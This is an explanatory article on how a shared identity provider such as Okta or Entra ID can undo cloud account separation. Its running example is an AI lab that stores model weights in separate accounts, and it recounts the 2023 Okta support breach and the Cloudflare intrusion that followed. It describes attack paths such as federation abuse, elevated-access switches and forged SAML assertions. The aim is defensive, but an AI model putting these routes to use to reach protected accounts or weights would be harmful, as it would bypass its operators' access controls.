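# Shared identity providers as a single point of failure across cloud accounts

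## What is an identity provider, and why connect every cloud account to one?

An identity provider is a service that checks who a person or program is and confirms it to other systems. Companies use one so that an employee can sign in once and then open email, source code, payroll and cloud servers without a separate password for each. Two well-known examples are Okta and Microsoft Entra ID, which handles sign-in for Microsoft 365 and the Azure cloud. But organisations divide their cloud systems into compartments so that an intruder in one cannot reach the others, and an identity provider that gives access to all of them can undo that separation.

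A cloud account is the unit in which a cloud provider separates resources and permissions. Amazon Web Services (AWS) calls it an account, Microsoft Azure a subscription and Google Cloud a project. It is easily confused with a person's login, so Okta's *Learn about Amazon Web Services integration* includes a note distinguishing the two. AWS (2025) describes the account as an isolation boundary for identity and access, meaning that nothing in one account can reach another until the customer explicitly allows it. An organisation may have a few accounts or thousands. Dividing systems among them is called account separation, and AWS strongly recommends it for keeping production systems away from development and testing.

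An AI lab might have five cloud accounts. The first holds corporate systems such as finance and personnel records. The second is for training and stores the model weights, the trained parameters that make up a model. The third is for evaluation, where researchers test models and run a lot of untrusted code. The fourth is for inference, where models answer customers' requests. The fifth holds the encryption keys that unlock the stored weights. If a faulty test program lets an intruder take over the evaluation account, the intruder can wreck everything in it but cannot read the training storage or use the encryption keys, because the accounts that hold them have not granted the evaluation account any access. This is what AWS means when it calls an account a unit of security protection.

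A research engineer may need the training, evaluation and inference accounts on the same afternoon, and a few infrastructure administrators need all five accounts. AWS stores users and permissions separately for each account, so the lab could give the engineer three users, each with its own credentials. Microsoft calls the result "identity silos" and says most organisations prefer single sign-on.

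### One sign-in, step by step

Single sign-on across separate systems depends on federation, in which a system accepts users whose identity an outside identity provider has verified. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (Temoshok, Richer and colleagues, 2025), the US government's technical standard on the subject, calls the accepting system the relying party. The relying party never checks the user's password or security key itself.

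Suppose the lab's staff sign in to AWS through Okta. Okta serves many customers, and the lab's own directory and settings within Okta are its tenant. Before anyone can sign in, the lab's administrators give AWS the key it needs to verify Okta's signatures. They also copy their users and groups from Okta into AWS, because the sign-in protocol (SAML) gives AWS no way to look up users and groups in Okta, as AWS's *External identity providers* explains. Then they assign roles, which are sets of permissions that a person takes on for a limited time. For example, the group of evaluation engineers gets a role in the evaluation account.

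A sign-in then runs as follows:

1. The engineer opens the AWS access portal. AWS holds no password for the engineer and redirects the browser to the lab's Okta tenant.
2. Okta asks for a password and a second factor, such as a hardware security key, and applies the lab's sign-in policy.
3. Okta writes an assertion, a statement that tells AWS who is signing in and often which groups they belong to. Okta signs it with its signing key, a secret that nobody else should hold.
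4. The browser delivers the assertion to AWS, which checks the signature. A valid signature shows that the holder of the signing key made the statement and that nobody has altered it since. Whether the statement is true is another matter.
5. AWS starts a session and gives the browser a session token, the data that keeps the engineer signed in. Okta will have left a token of its own in the same browser. Whoever copies such a token can often act as the engineer without a password or second factor.
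6. The engineer picks an account and a role, and AWS issues temporary credentials for that role.

The engineer never handles an AWS password, as AWS notes in its own walk-through of a similar sign-in that starts at the identity provider's portal. The credentials at the end are short-lived: AWS gives those for its command-line tool a life of 60 minutes, after which the engineer can fetch new ones. The session behind them lasts much longer. According to AWS's *Understanding authentication sessions in IAM Identity Center*, one session opens every account assigned to the user without a further sign-in, and an administrator can set it to last up to 90 days. (IAM Identity Center is the AWS service that connects an organisation's accounts to its identity provider.)

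AWS receives only the assertion and does not observe the login that preceded it. Temoshok and colleagues point out that a relying party takes no part in the authentication and so cannot determine how strong it was. The relying party has to trust the identity provider's assertion, and a thief with the signing key can forge one for any user. Galluzzo and Regenscheid (2025), in *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse*, a draft from the US standards institute NIST, liken a failure to protect the key to giving attackers the "keys to the kingdom". Their example is the SolarWinds espionage campaign discovered in 2020, in which intruders bypassed multifactor authentication by forging assertions. Galluzzo added in Fierce Network's *Identity token management is critical for CSPs in the AI era* that a stolen signing key makes attacks much harder to detect, since the forgeries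 look legitimate.

At the highest of its three assurance levels, the NIST standard protects against a compromised identity provider by requiring the user to also prove control of a security key or similar device directly to the relying party. The sign-in described above doesn't include this step.

### In front of the cloud, or underneath it

Staff usually sign in through Okta before they reach a cloud. Okta tells administrators to connect it to AWS once, after which staff can reach their assigned accounts across the whole organisation. AWS still has its own permission system. The lab could replace Okta with another provider, and each account would keep its root user, the built-in login with full access to that account.

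Entra ID can do the same job for AWS, and Microsoft advertises it as a way to govern access across hundreds of AWS accounts from one place. In Azure, according to Microsoft, every subscription relies on an Entra tenant to authenticate and authorise its users. A subscription can trust only one tenant, but several subscriptions can share one. When a subscription moves to another tenant, users lose their roles, and the vaults that store encryption keys become inaccessible until an administrator repairs them.

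If the lab had built its five compartments as Azure subscriptions in one tenant, they would share a directory even if nobody had chosen single sign-on. Putting Okta in front would change where staff type their passwords, but the subscriptions would still depend on Entra ID, and the lab would have two identity services to defend. Microsoft says a single tenant meets most needs for separating environments, but that complete isolation of resources and identities requires more than one tenant.

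### The case for centralising

For most organisations, separate logins in each account would be worse than a shared identity provider, even though they would avoid the shared dependency. Suppose the lab has 200 technical staff who each need access to three accounts. Without federation, it must manage 600 AWS logins, known as IAM users. Their passwords and access keys, which AWS calls long-term credentials, do not expire. Somebody has to set up a second factor for each login and remember to remove all three when an engineer resigns.

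In practice people forget. Datadog (2025), a company that sells cloud monitoring and security tools, found that 59% of AWS IAM users had an access key more than a year old, and warned that such keys frequently leak in source code and build logs. The 2026 edition of Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* put the share with keys more than three years old at 30%, up from 20% in 2023. These figures are slightly weaker evidence about staff logins than they seem, because an IAM user can represent a program as well as a person, and moving staff to single sign-on doesn't replace the programs' keys. They still show that people often leave credentials in place for years when nothing forces a change.

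The first item in AWS's *Security best practices in IAM* is to require people to sign in through an identity provider and use temporary credentials. AWS's *SEC02-BP04 Rely on a centralized identity provider* rates the risk of not centralising as high. A single provider lets the security team create, change, revoke and audit access in one place. The team can also apply one multifactor authentication rule to everybody and check one sign-in log for odd behaviour. If the provider takes its list of staff from the personnel system, employees who leave automatically lose access to every connected account.

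That last benefit can take hours to take full effect. When an administrator disables a user in IAM Identity Center, AWS blocks new sessions immediately and ends sessions in connected applications within about 30 minutes. However, a role session already open in a cloud account continues until it expires, which can take up to 12 hours. Signing out at an outside provider such as Okta also doesn't sign the user out of AWS, because Identity Center does not support SAML single logout. The delay matters little for an ordinary resignation, but during an intrusion an attacker could keep using an open session.

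*Cloud-based identity providers and authentication*, official guidance from New Zealand's computer emergency response team (CERT NZ), is more guarded than the industry's view. It lists many of the same advantages and adds that a central provider can enforce multifactor authentication for applications that do not offer it themselves. But it warns that the risk grows with every system an organisation connects, because one user's login may then give access to many of them. CERT NZ sees many incidents that begin with phishing for these logins, most commonly where the organisation had not configured multifactor authentication properly.

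Some of the reliance on a single identity provider comes from AWS's product design. AWS calls Identity Center its "recommended front door", and the service accepts only one outside identity provider at a time. The older method, connecting a provider directly to each account, allows a different provider for each but takes more work. AWS's *Account access manager* now lists that method as suitable for workloads (programs) and recommends Identity Center or account access manager for people. When AWS (2026) launched account access manager in August, it named "a single point of federation" as one of the benefits.

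Centralising greatly reduces common failures, such as forgotten keys and ex-employees who can still log in. In exchange, the organisation accepts a rarer failure with much wider effects, and the risk that staff can't work when the provider is down. This is a good trade-off for a company whose accounts hold nothing exceptional. It is less obviously good when an account holds something nobody can take back once it is copied, such as model weights.

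### Three levels of compromise

"The identity provider was hacked" can describe events of very different size, so it is worth fixing some terms.

In a session compromise, the attacker acts as one user, usually by stealing a session token or by phishing a password where the second factor is weak. The attacker can reach whatever that user can. For the lab's research engineer, this means training, evaluation and inference, but not corporate systems or encryption keys. Account separation still limits the damage, more so if the lab has granted roles sparingly.

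In a tenant compromise, the attacker controls an administrator account in the customer's own tenant. With sufficient rights, the attacker can change group memberships or replace another user's second factor, and so may be able to enter all five cloud accounts. Other customers of the same provider are unaffected. A session compromise is also a tenant compromise if the stolen session belongs to a tenant administrator.

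A provider compromise happens inside Okta's or Microsoft's own service, in its support tools, software or signing keys. It can affect many customers, none of whom can repair it. In Galluzzo and Regenscheid's example of how responsibility is divided for software sold as a cloud service, the provider issues and signs tokens, while the customer sets access policies, multifactor authentication and session rules. If a company runs its own sign-in server, as victims of the SolarWinds campaign did, the company holds the signing key, and theft of that key counts as a tenant compromise.

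These terms refer to what the attacker controls, which may differ from where the attack began. For example, an intruder who breaks into a provider's systems may steal only a few customers' session tokens. Each of those customers then faces a session compromise, and how far it spreads depends on whose sessions were stolen.

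## How does control of the identity provider become control of the accounts?

An attacker with a stolen session can access whatever its owner could. An attacker with administrator rights in the tenant can go much further, because administrators control the records of user identity and group membership that every connected cloud account relies on. How much access this control gives depends on how each cloud assigns permissions to users and groups, which differs between Azure, AWS and Google Cloud.

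### Inside the tenant

The crudest option is for an attacker with administrator rights to reset an employee's second factor, enrol a new one and sign in as that employee. The employee will probably notice, since their own security key stops working. Adding a user the attacker already controls to a privileged group is less noticeable. Okta's *Cross-Tenant Impersonation* (2023) describes intruders who gained Super Administrator, the most powerful Okta role, and used both methods. In some cases they also removed the second-factor requirement from the customer's sign-in policies.

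The same intruders attached a second identity provider to the tenant. Okta calls the feature inbound federation: a tenant accepts users whom another identity provider has already verified. It is popular after mergers, when it can save months of work. An attacker can misuse it in five steps:

1. The attacker sets up an identity provider of their own, which can be another Okta tenant.
2. Using administrator rights in the victim's tenant, the attacker registers the new provider as a trusted source of sign-ins.
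3. In the new provider, the attacker edits a username to match that of a chosen employee, such as the head of infrastructure.
4. The attacker signs in to the new provider, where they set the rules.
5. The victim's tenant matches the username and opens that employee's applications, including any cloud accounts.

The employee's password and security key still work, so the employee has no reason to suspect anything. The attacker can impersonate someone else by editing the username again. Okta logs the creation of an identity provider and each sign-in through one, so a company that never uses inbound federation can treat either event as an alarm. By default, only Super Administrators and Org Administrators can add a provider, though a company can delegate the right to a custom role.

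Entra ID had a related weakness that an attacker could use without any administrator rights in the tenant. One Entra tenant can trust several outside providers, each for its own domain. Entra ID matches an incoming token to a user by a permanent identifier, and by default it did not check that the user belonged to that provider's domain. Suppose the lab buys a startup and keeps the startup's sign-in server running. According to Microsoft's documentation page *Strengthen federated sign-in security* (2026), an attacker who controlled that server could create a user there with a lab employee's identifier, and Entra ID would sign the attacker in as that employee.

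The attacker has to know the identifier, and the server has to allow arbitrary values. A week after publishing *Strengthen federated sign-in security*, Microsoft revised the page to stress these prerequisites and to point out that the tenant's own multifactor and device rules can still block the sign-in.

Microsoft now compares the two domains and rejects a mismatch. According to Microsoft's customer notice *MC1303719* (2026), the check already applied to federated domains added since December 2025 and was scheduled to reach older ones in the second half of August 2026. Administrators in any of three roles below Global Administrator can switch it off, though Microsoft strongly discourages this. The check therefore limits what a compromised outside provider can do, but it doesn't stop an intruder who already holds one of those roles.

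### Azure: one setting

Microsoft separates Entra roles, which cover the directory, from Azure roles, which cover subscriptions and the resources in them. According to Microsoft's *Elevate access to manage all Azure subscriptions and management groups*, a role in one system grants no access in the other. A Global Administrator, who holds the most powerful role in an Entra tenant, may have no access to any of the company's subscriptions.

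A Global Administrator can gain access to the tenant's Azure resources without anyone else's help. The tenant's properties page has a setting labelled "Access management for Azure resources", which only Global Administrators can use. Switching it on gives them the User Access Administrator role at root scope, the level above every subscription in the tenant. That role lets them view all resources and assign roles anywhere below that level. An attacker who controls the account can then assign themselves a role that can read the data, in whichever subscription holds it. If the lab kept its weights in Azure, a Global Administrator could reach them by changing one setting and assigning one role.

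Microsoft provides the elevated access setting for recovery, for example when the only person with access to a subscription has lost it. *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* describes it as a "break-glass" option that exists by design. Its author had warned in 2020 that a Global Administrator could use it to take control of Azure without anyone knowing. Microsoft has since made this easier to spot by adding a banner that counts users with elevated access and entries in the directory's audit log. It has also added a page for removing their access.

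The elevated role also remains after the Global Administrator role that allowed it is removed. Companies often use Privileged Identity Management, a Microsoft tool that lets administrators activate a powerful role only when they need it. Deactivating Global Administrator in that tool does not switch the Azure setting back. If a security team only removes an intruder from the Global Administrator role, the intruder can still assign roles in every subscription.

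If the lab's Global Administrators sign in through Okta, an attacker who controls the Okta tenant can impersonate one of them and then switch on the setting, unless Entra ID requires a further check of its own.

### AWS: group membership

AWS documents no comparable switch for its outside identity providers. The usual path runs through ordinary group membership, in three stages.

First, automatic synchronisation usually keeps AWS's copy of the users and groups up to date. After a company turns this on, administrators can no longer add or edit users in the IAM Identity Center console and must do so at the provider, according to AWS's *Provision users and groups from an external identity provider using SCIM*. Second, an AWS administrator defines a permission set, such as "read-only" or "administrator", and assigns it to a group in one or more accounts. AWS recommends assigning access to groups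 rather than individuals, so that somebody who changes teams gets the new team's permissions automatically. Third, Identity Center creates a matching role in each of those accounts.

A tenant administrator in Okta can give a user access to the lab's AWS accounts by adding them to the lab's infrastructure group. When the next update reaches AWS, the user gets the group's roles in every account where the group has any. The change needs no approval on the AWS side, and Identity Center doesn't require a second factor because AWS leaves multifactor authentication to the outside identity provider.

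The Okta administrator's control is limited, at least at first, because they decide who is in the infrastructure group but AWS administrators decide what the group may do. If no synchronised user or group has access to the training account, editing groups in Okta will not give anyone access to it.

The limit disappears if a synchronised group can administer the management account, the account from which a company created its AWS organisation. Administrators there can create permission sets, assign them to any account in the organisation and replace the identity provider. A company can also delegate most of this work to another account, whose administrators can do the same for every account except the management account. AWS's incident responders report in *Unauthorized tactic spotlight* that they have seen intruders create a permission set and then assign it to one account after another.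 They say intruders need only be able to write to the customer's user directory at the provider, for instance by creating a user.

The older method, which connects the provider directly to each account, gives the provider more power because the provider holds the mapping from people to roles. A tenant administrator can choose both the user and the role, as long as the account has set up that role to trust the provider. Identity Center puts all the accounts behind a single sign-in point, but it also moves part of the decision about who gets which role from Okta to AWS.

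### Google Cloud: two paths

Google Cloud takes its users from a directory, either Cloud Identity or Google Workspace, which adds email and documents. Each directory has at most one organisation, the container that holds all the company's projects. In a company that already used Workspace, the directory's most powerful administrators, called super admins, may be the people who look after email.

A super admin can change the organisation's access policy, so they can give themselves any role, including Organization Administrator. An Organization Administrator can take control of any resource in any project. Google Cloud tells customers to assume that super admins have full access to everything in the organisation. Its *Super administrator account best practices* recommends keeping super admins out of the Organization Administrator group. This is sensible for daily work, but it doesn't stop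 a hostile super admin from granting the role to anyone.

An administrator of an outside provider such as Okta can't directly use it to impersonate a Google super admin. Super admins bypass single sign-on and log in to Google itself, so that they can still get in when single sign-on breaks.

But someone who controls Okta can still gain control of the organisation through groups. Google Cloud recommends giving roles to groups and managing their membership in the company's existing identity provider. Its model setup includes a group with the Organization Administrator role. If the lab follows that advice, an Okta tenant administrator can add a user to this group and gain control of every project without becoming a super admin.

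Like any relying party, Google cannot check that the provider identified the right person. It advises companies to give administrative access to the provider only to people they would also trust as super admins. It gives the same advice about access to the machines the provider runs on and the database the provider takes its users from.

### Forged assertions

Resetting a factor, editing a group or attaching a provider changes the tenant, and its log should record the change. A thief who has copied the signing key can forge assertions without accessing the tenant.

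Slides from a talk at the security conference Black Hat describe the thief as a rogue identity provider that can produce assertions offline, on the attacker's own machines. The real provider takes no part in the sign-in, so it doesn't apply its multifactor rules or log the visit. The cloud account still records the sign-in, but a company that monitors only its identity provider can miss the intruder.

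CyberArk's *Golden SAML*, which named the technique in 2017, used AWS as its example. Besides the signing key, the attacker needed mostly configuration details: the provider's name and public certificate, a username, the AWS account number and the name of the role to take. To get the key, the attacker needed control of the user account used by AD FS, Microsoft's software for in-house sign-in servers, but not of the whole company network.

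In that example the forger names the role, because the provider connects directly to the account. With Identity Center, AWS takes group membership from its synchronised copy and permissions from its own assignments. A forged assertion can therefore impersonate any user already synchronised to AWS, with that user's roles, but it cannot move the user into another group. This limit helps little in practice, because the forger can impersonate an infrastructure administrator.

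To recover from a tenant compromise, the security team can remove the intruder's administrator rights and reverse the changes. If the signing key has leaked, changing passwords doesn't help, so the company has to replace the key and make every connected system stop accepting the old one.

An intruder with enough administrative privileges can combine the two approaches and obtain a trusted key without stealing one. MITRE's *Forge Web Credentials* notes that an intruder who can establish a new federation trust can connect their own server and generate a signing certificate for it.

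### What stays out of reach

Controlling the provider doesn't give an attacker control of the identities that a cloud account or directory manages directly. On AWS, these include the root user and any IAM users created in the account. On Google Cloud, they are the super admins, including the emergency access accounts that Google Cloud recommends for every organisation. Azure subscriptions have no separate user list because they take their users from the tenant.

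These local identities mainly help the owner get back in. They don't keep out an intruder who has already obtained an administrator role through the provider and may be able to delete or alter IAM users. AWS's incident responders therefore take control of the management account's root user first. Anyone who remains in that account can undo the rest of the clean-up, and the policies that restrict an organisation's other accounts do not apply to the management account.

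A check that the cloud provider runs itself can also stop an attacker who controls the identity provider. Google's post-SSO verification adds a second step at Google after each single sign-on. Google warns that users without it are open to forged credentials if the identity provider is compromised.

A cloud rule requiring several people to approve an action would be stronger still, since one false identity would not be enough. AWS has such a feature, but its *What is Multi-party approval?* lists only seven protected operations, four for a specially isolated type of backup vault and three for payment encryption. Reading a storage bucket and decrypting a file are not among them, so the feature could not stop someone from copying model weights.

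The feature also requires IAM Identity Center. If all the approvers sign in through the lab's Okta tenant, a tenant administrator could impersonate each of them and approve the request. An administrator can avoid this problem by following AWS's recovery procedure for the backup vaults, which is to create a new organisation with its own Identity Center and set up the approvers there.

The strongest protection for an account is not to trust the provider at all. A Global Administrator's Azure setting covers only the subscriptions in the administrator's own tenant. On Google Cloud, an Organization Administrator has no access to another organisation's resources unless somebody there grants it. An AWS account outside the organisation, with no connection to the provider, is not set up to accept the provider's assertions.

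### An example with six accounts

The lab from the previous section has five AWS accounts: corporate, training, evaluation, inference and encryption keys. It needs a sixth, the management account, to manage them together. All six accept sign-ins through Okta. The infrastructure group has an administrator role in each account, while one of the engineers may use only the evaluation and inference accounts.

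The lab then takes the encryption-key account out of federation. It deletes the account's assignments in Identity Center and creates two local users, each with a hardware security key, for the people who look after the encryption keys. The table lists the accounts an attacker can enter by signing in through Okta.

| Account | With the engineer's stolen session | As tenant administrator | As tenant administrator, after the change |
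|---|---|---|---|
| Management | No | Yes | Yes |
| Corporate | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Inference | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Encryption keys | No | Yes | No |

An attacker with the engineer's session reaches two of the six accounts, and account separation works as intended. A tenant administrator can reach all six by adding a user to the infrastructure group. After the change, the same administrator can reach five, but several links could restore access to the sixth.

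The quickest route is for an attacker who has entered the management account to assign the infrastructure group to the key account again, which restores the access the lab had removed. This works because Identity Center can create its own role in every account in the organisation to manage access, and the key account still belongs to it.

Another link depends on how the lab created the key account. When a company creates an account from within its organisation, AWS automatically adds the role OrganizationAccountAccessRole. According to AWS, this role has full administrative permissions and is open to users and roles in the management account. AWS's *Creating OrganizationAccountAccessRole for an invited account with Amazon Organizations* notes that an existing account that joined by invitation doesn't get the role automatically. An administrator may still have added it by hand. Two accounts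 can look identical in the Identity Center console even if only one has the role.

The attacker can also get in through the root user, though more slowly. A company can delete the root passwords of its member accounts, and new accounts created in an organisation have none by default, according to AWS's *Centralize root access for member accounts*. But the management account can allow password recovery again, and AWS explains that anyone who can read the root user's email can then set a new password and sign in. If that mailbox is in the lab's ordinary email system, which staff open through Okta, the attacker controls both the recovery setting and the mailbox.

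Deleting the Identity Center assignments also doesn't remove any direct connection between Okta and the key account, which the lab may have set up years earlier and forgotten. AWS tells incident responders to look for identity providers registered inside individual accounts, because intruders can create them too.

The last link is harder to remove because programs in the training and inference accounts have to decrypt the weights. The key account must therefore let certain roles in those accounts use its keys. An attacker who administers the training account can take over such a role and decrypt the weights there, without entering the key account. Removing the key account from federation helps prevent an attacker from deleting the keys or granting new access to them. To protect the weights from theft, the lab would also have to take the accounts that can decrypt them out of federation.

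In Azure, the lab could not make the equivalent change if the subscription stayed in the same tenant, because the root-scope role covers all of the tenant's subscriptions. *Entra & Azure Elevated Access Revisited* recommends putting sensitive systems in another tenant. On Google Cloud, the lab would need a second organisation with its own directory and new users. If it gave access to its existing Workspace users instead, a Workspace super admin could use domain-wide delegation to impersonate one of them and get back in.

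An attacker may also gain control through the internet domain name that identifies the Google directory. Google warns that an attacker who can add records to the domain's DNS, the system that directs traffic for the name, might be able to reset a super admin's password. If the company's existing DNS can't meet a workload's security needs, Google suggests registering a new domain with separate DNS servers.

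## What did the 2023 breach of Okta's support system expose?

In autumn 2023 an intruder spent almost three weeks in Okta's customer support system. That system is separate from the service that signs customers' staff in, which kept running normally. But customers had uploaded recordings of their browser sessions to the support system, and some of the recordings contained session tokens that still worked. The intruder used these tokens to hijack Okta sessions at five customers. Three of them have published reports, and in each case the hijacked session had administrator rights, so the break-in at Okta also compromised the customer's own Okta tenant.

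### A password in a personal Google account

In *Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support Case Management System*, Okta's chief security officer, Bradbury (2023), traced the break-in to a service account, an account for a program rather than a person. The account could view and update customers' support cases. An Okta employee had saved its username and password to a personal Google profile while signed in to that profile in Chrome on a work laptop. Bradbury thought the intruder had most likely got them by compromising the employee's Google account or personal device.

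According to KrebsOnSecurity (2023), companies generally can't protect a service account with a second factor because it is meant for programs. The article quotes Dan Goodin of Ars Technica, who argued that Okta should still have required more than a password, for example by limiting the IP addresses that could connect.

The valuable attachments in the support system were HAR (HTTP Archive) files, which record the traffic between a browser and a website. Okta's support staff ask for them when they need to reproduce a customer's problem. The files can contain session tokens, so an administrator who uploads an unedited one may be giving Okta a token that works until their session ends. Okta's first public notice, Bradbury's *Tracking Unauthorized Access to Okta's Support System* (20 October), advised customers to remove all credentials and tokens from a HAR file before sharing it.

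The intruder had access from 28 September to 17 October and opened files belonging to 134 customers, less than 1% of Okta's total. Only some of the files were HAR files containing session tokens.

### Why Okta missed the downloads for 14 days

The password manager company 1Password reported suspicious activity to Okta on 29 September, one day after the intruder got in. BeyondTrust, which sells access-management software, followed on 2 October, and a third customer, which Okta has not named, on 12 October. Okta began investigating on 29 September but found no suspicious downloads until after 13 October.

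Okta's investigators missed the intruder's downloads because they were looking at access to support cases and at the log entries linked to those cases. When somebody opened a file from within a case, the support system logged one type of event. The intruder used a separate Files tab instead, and the system logged those downloads as a different type of event with a different record ID.

Because of the same gap, 1Password suspected its own equipment. According to 1Password's *Security Incident report* (2023), Okta's logs showed that the support engineer had not opened the company's HAR file until after the attack. 1Password's security team tested the logs by downloading the file from the support case, and the download appeared in them, but the intruder had not downloaded the file that way. The team came to think that malware on an IT employee's laptop was the most likely cause, although a scan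 had found none.

By 3 October, BeyondTrust's investigators had ruled out their own systems, concluded that Okta's support system was probably compromised and asked Okta's support staff to alert Okta's security team. Ten days later, BeyondTrust gave Okta an IP address that the intruder had used. Okta searched for the address and found the service account on 16 October. It disabled the account the next day, 18 days after 1Password's first report.

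Bradbury defended the delay in The Record's *Okta defends 2-week gap in response to identity token theft*. He said Okta had suspected malware or phishing at 1Password, the most common causes of stolen session tokens, and that the customers' early findings had been of limited help. Malware or phishing was a reasonable first guess about one customer, but it is harder to defend after 3 October, when a second customer had been attacked just after sending a file to the same support desk and was telling Okta where to look.

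The stolen tokens still worked after Okta disabled the service account. On 17 October, Okta revoked the tokens it knew about, but its copy of the logs was missing the intruder's final hours. Okta identified further files from a complete copy on 19 October and revoked the tokens in those too. By then the intruder had used one against the internet security company Cloudflare.

### The longer list

On 29 November Okta revised its account, disclosing that the intruder had also downloaded the names and email addresses of nearly all users of the support system. It made the disclosure in a blog post attached to its *Form 8-K* (2023), a filing with the US financial regulator. The intruder had obtained the data on the first day by running a report that listed every user. Okta's investigators had recreated the report in their original analysis, but with a filter on, so their version was much shorter.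 In November they noticed that the intruder's file was larger than theirs, and when they removed the filter, the sizes roughly matched.

The report contained no passwords, and for 99.6% of the users, Okta said, the only contact details in it were a name and an email address (KrebsOnSecurity gave the figure as nearly 97%). But many of the people listed were Okta administrators, who signed in to the support system with the same accounts they used in their own tenants. That summer, callers had tricked several Okta customers' help desks into resetting administrators' second factors, and the list would help anyone planning the same attack. About 6% of customers, more than 1,000 companies by KrebsOnSecurity's count, did not require a second factor for their administrators. Okta had no evidence that anyone was using the list.

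Customers in two of Okta's environments for US government work were not on the list because Okta ran a separate support system for them, which the intruder never entered.

Okta hired the forensics company Stroz Friedberg to check its findings. Okta's chief executive, Todd McKinnon, told investors on an earnings call (Okta, 2023) that the company would share the results with customers and the public. When the investigation closed, Okta announced that Stroz Friedberg had found no evidence of further malicious activity, but offered the report only to customers and partners.

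### Three customers' accounts

All three customers that published reports noticed the intruder on the day of the attack. Two of them then waited more than two weeks for Okta to confirm that it was the source.

| Customer | Intruder used the token | What the intruder did in the Okta tenant | Customer had confirmation of the breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1Password | 29 September | Altered and activated an identity provider | 20 October |
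| BeyondTrust | 2 October | Created a user disguised as a service account | 19 October |
| Cloudflare | 18 October | Compromised two employees' accounts | 19 October |

A member of 1Password's IT team had made a HAR file at the request of Okta's support staff. In the early hours of 29 September, the intruder used the session in that file to enter the administration pages of 1Password's Okta tenant. Okta blocked the intruder's attempt to open the employee's dashboard. The intruder then altered an existing identity provider connection, activated it and requested a list of administrators. Okta emailed the employee about the list, and the employee, who had not requested it, told the security team.

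The connection was to 1Password's production Google environment. Once it was active, Okta was supposed to accept sign-ins that Google had authenticated. Okta had warned a month earlier that an intruder can use this kind of arrangement, called inbound federation, to impersonate other users in the tenant. On 2 October the intruder came back and tried to sign in through Google, but 1Password had already removed the connection.

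It is uncertain whether the attempt would have worked otherwise. TechTarget's *1Password stops attack linked to Okta breach* (2023) says the intruder set up their own identity provider on Google. If so, they could have authenticated anyone they liked. 1Password's report instead describes an existing connection to the company's Google environment, in which case the intruder would probably also have needed a working Google login at 1Password. The company did not know whether they had one. After receiving more logs from Okta, it confirmed that the attack had not affected its Google environment, according to Canahuati's *Okta Support System incident and 1Password* (2023).

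1Password thought the attack resembled the summer's help-desk attacks but told TechTarget it had no evidence that they were connected. Afterward, it blocked sign-ins to Okta through other identity providers, shortened administrators' sessions and reduced the number of super administrators.

According to BeyondTrust (2023), one of its administrators uploaded a HAR file to Okta's support system on 2 October, and within 30 minutes somebody was using the administrator's session from an IP address in Malaysia. The administrator's phishing-resistant second factor did not protect against the use of a copied session.

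BeyondTrust had a stricter rule than Okta's default for the admin console, the web pages where administrators manage the tenant. Only devices that BeyondTrust managed, with Okta's verification app installed, could open it, which kept the intruder out. The intruder couldn't open the main dashboard either, because it required a further check.

But administrators can also manage a tenant through Okta's API, which lets software send it commands directly. The API accepted the stolen session cookie, and the console's device rule did not apply there. According to BeyondTrust, only the tenant's general session policy covers API commands, and that policy is often looser. The intruder used the API to create a user called "svc_network_backup", a name chosen to look like one of the company's service accounts.

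BeyondTrust's security team disabled the new user account before anyone could use it. Its monitoring had picked up several warning signs, such as administrative activity from an unfamiliar country with no preceding login. BeyondTrust sells the monitoring product it credits, so its praise is partly advertising, but the sequence of events does not depend on that praise.

The intruder attacked Cloudflare on 18 October, the day after Okta had shut them out of the support system. Zaman, Ferreira and colleagues (2023) report in *How Cloudflare mitigated yet another Okta compromise* that the intruder took a session token from a Cloudflare employee's support ticket, entered the company's Okta tenant with administrator rights and compromised two employees' accounts. Cloudflare detected the attack more than 24 hours before Okta notified it, and contacted Okta first.

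Cloudflare had also been affected by a breach of Okta in January 2022. It says its staff's hardware security keys stopped that attack. In 2023, however, the intruder had a session that was already open. Zaman and colleagues credit early detection and Cloudflare's internal access controls with stopping the intruder before they reached customer data or the production network. They urged Okta to act immediately on reports of compromise.

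At least four of the five customers whose sessions were hijacked seem to have noticed something wrong before Okta told them. Okta's timeline shows that 1Password, BeyondTrust and the unnamed company reported suspicious activity first. Cloudflare says it also noticed before Okta told it, but Okta's timeline records only that Okta identified the company as a target on 19 October.

### Cloudflare's second intrusion

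The Okta compromise leaked thousands of Cloudflare's credentials. Cloudflare meant to replace them all, but it missed one access token and the credentials of three service accounts because staff mistakenly believed they were unused. *Thanksgiving 2023 security incident*, by Prince, Graham-Cumming and Bourzikas, describes what an intruder did with these four in November. Zaman and colleagues had been too optimistic when they wrote in October that Cloudflare had stopped the intruder from establishing lasting access. Neither post explains how somebody with an Okta session had obtained the credentials.

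On 14 November the intruder began testing the credentials. They failed to log in to Cloudflare's Okta tenant and customer dashboard, but used one of the service accounts to get into an AWS environment that ran Cloudflare's app marketplace. Cloudflare had segmented this environment, so it had no access to the company's global network or customer data, and the intruder got no further from there.

The other credentials were more useful. The intruder used the token to get through Cloudflare's remote-access gateway the next day, then used an outside application's service account to gain administrator rights in Jira, the company's system for tracking bugs and tasks. They read 202 wiki pages and 36 of about two million tickets, including material on how Cloudflare replaces its secrets, ways around multifactor authentication and the company's response to the Okta breach. On 16 November they created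 a user account that looked like an ordinary employee's so they could return if Cloudflare closed the service account.

On 22 November the intruder installed remote-control software on the server and moved on to Cloudflare's source code. They viewed 120 of 11,904 code repositories and packaged 76 for download. Cloudflare couldn't establish whether those 76 had left its systems, so it assumed they had. Most of the 76 dealt with backups, remote access, the company's identity systems and the running of its global network. The intruder also tried and failed to access a server in a São Paulo data centre that was not yet in use.

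On 23 November, the intruder added the service account to an administrator group, which triggered an automatic alert to Cloudflare's security team two minutes later. The intruder's last known activity was the following morning. CrowdStrike, a security company that Cloudflare brought in, found nothing that Cloudflare's own investigators had missed. Cloudflare believes the attacker worked for a nation state and wanted lasting access to its global network.

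Cloudflare's clean-up was very large compared with its loss. The company replaced more than 5,000 credentials, ran forensic checks on 4,893 systems, and reinstalled and restarted every machine in its global network. It also sent the São Paulo equipment back to the manufacturers for inspection, and replaced it even though the manufacturers found nothing. The work was the company's highest priority for over a month.

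The intruder could not log in to Cloudflare's Okta tenant in November but still got into the Jira server, because the token and the service accounts worked without an Okta login. To recover from a tenant compromise, a company therefore has to end sessions, remove rogue users, and find and replace every credential the intruder could have copied, including those it thinks nobody uses.

### What Okta changed

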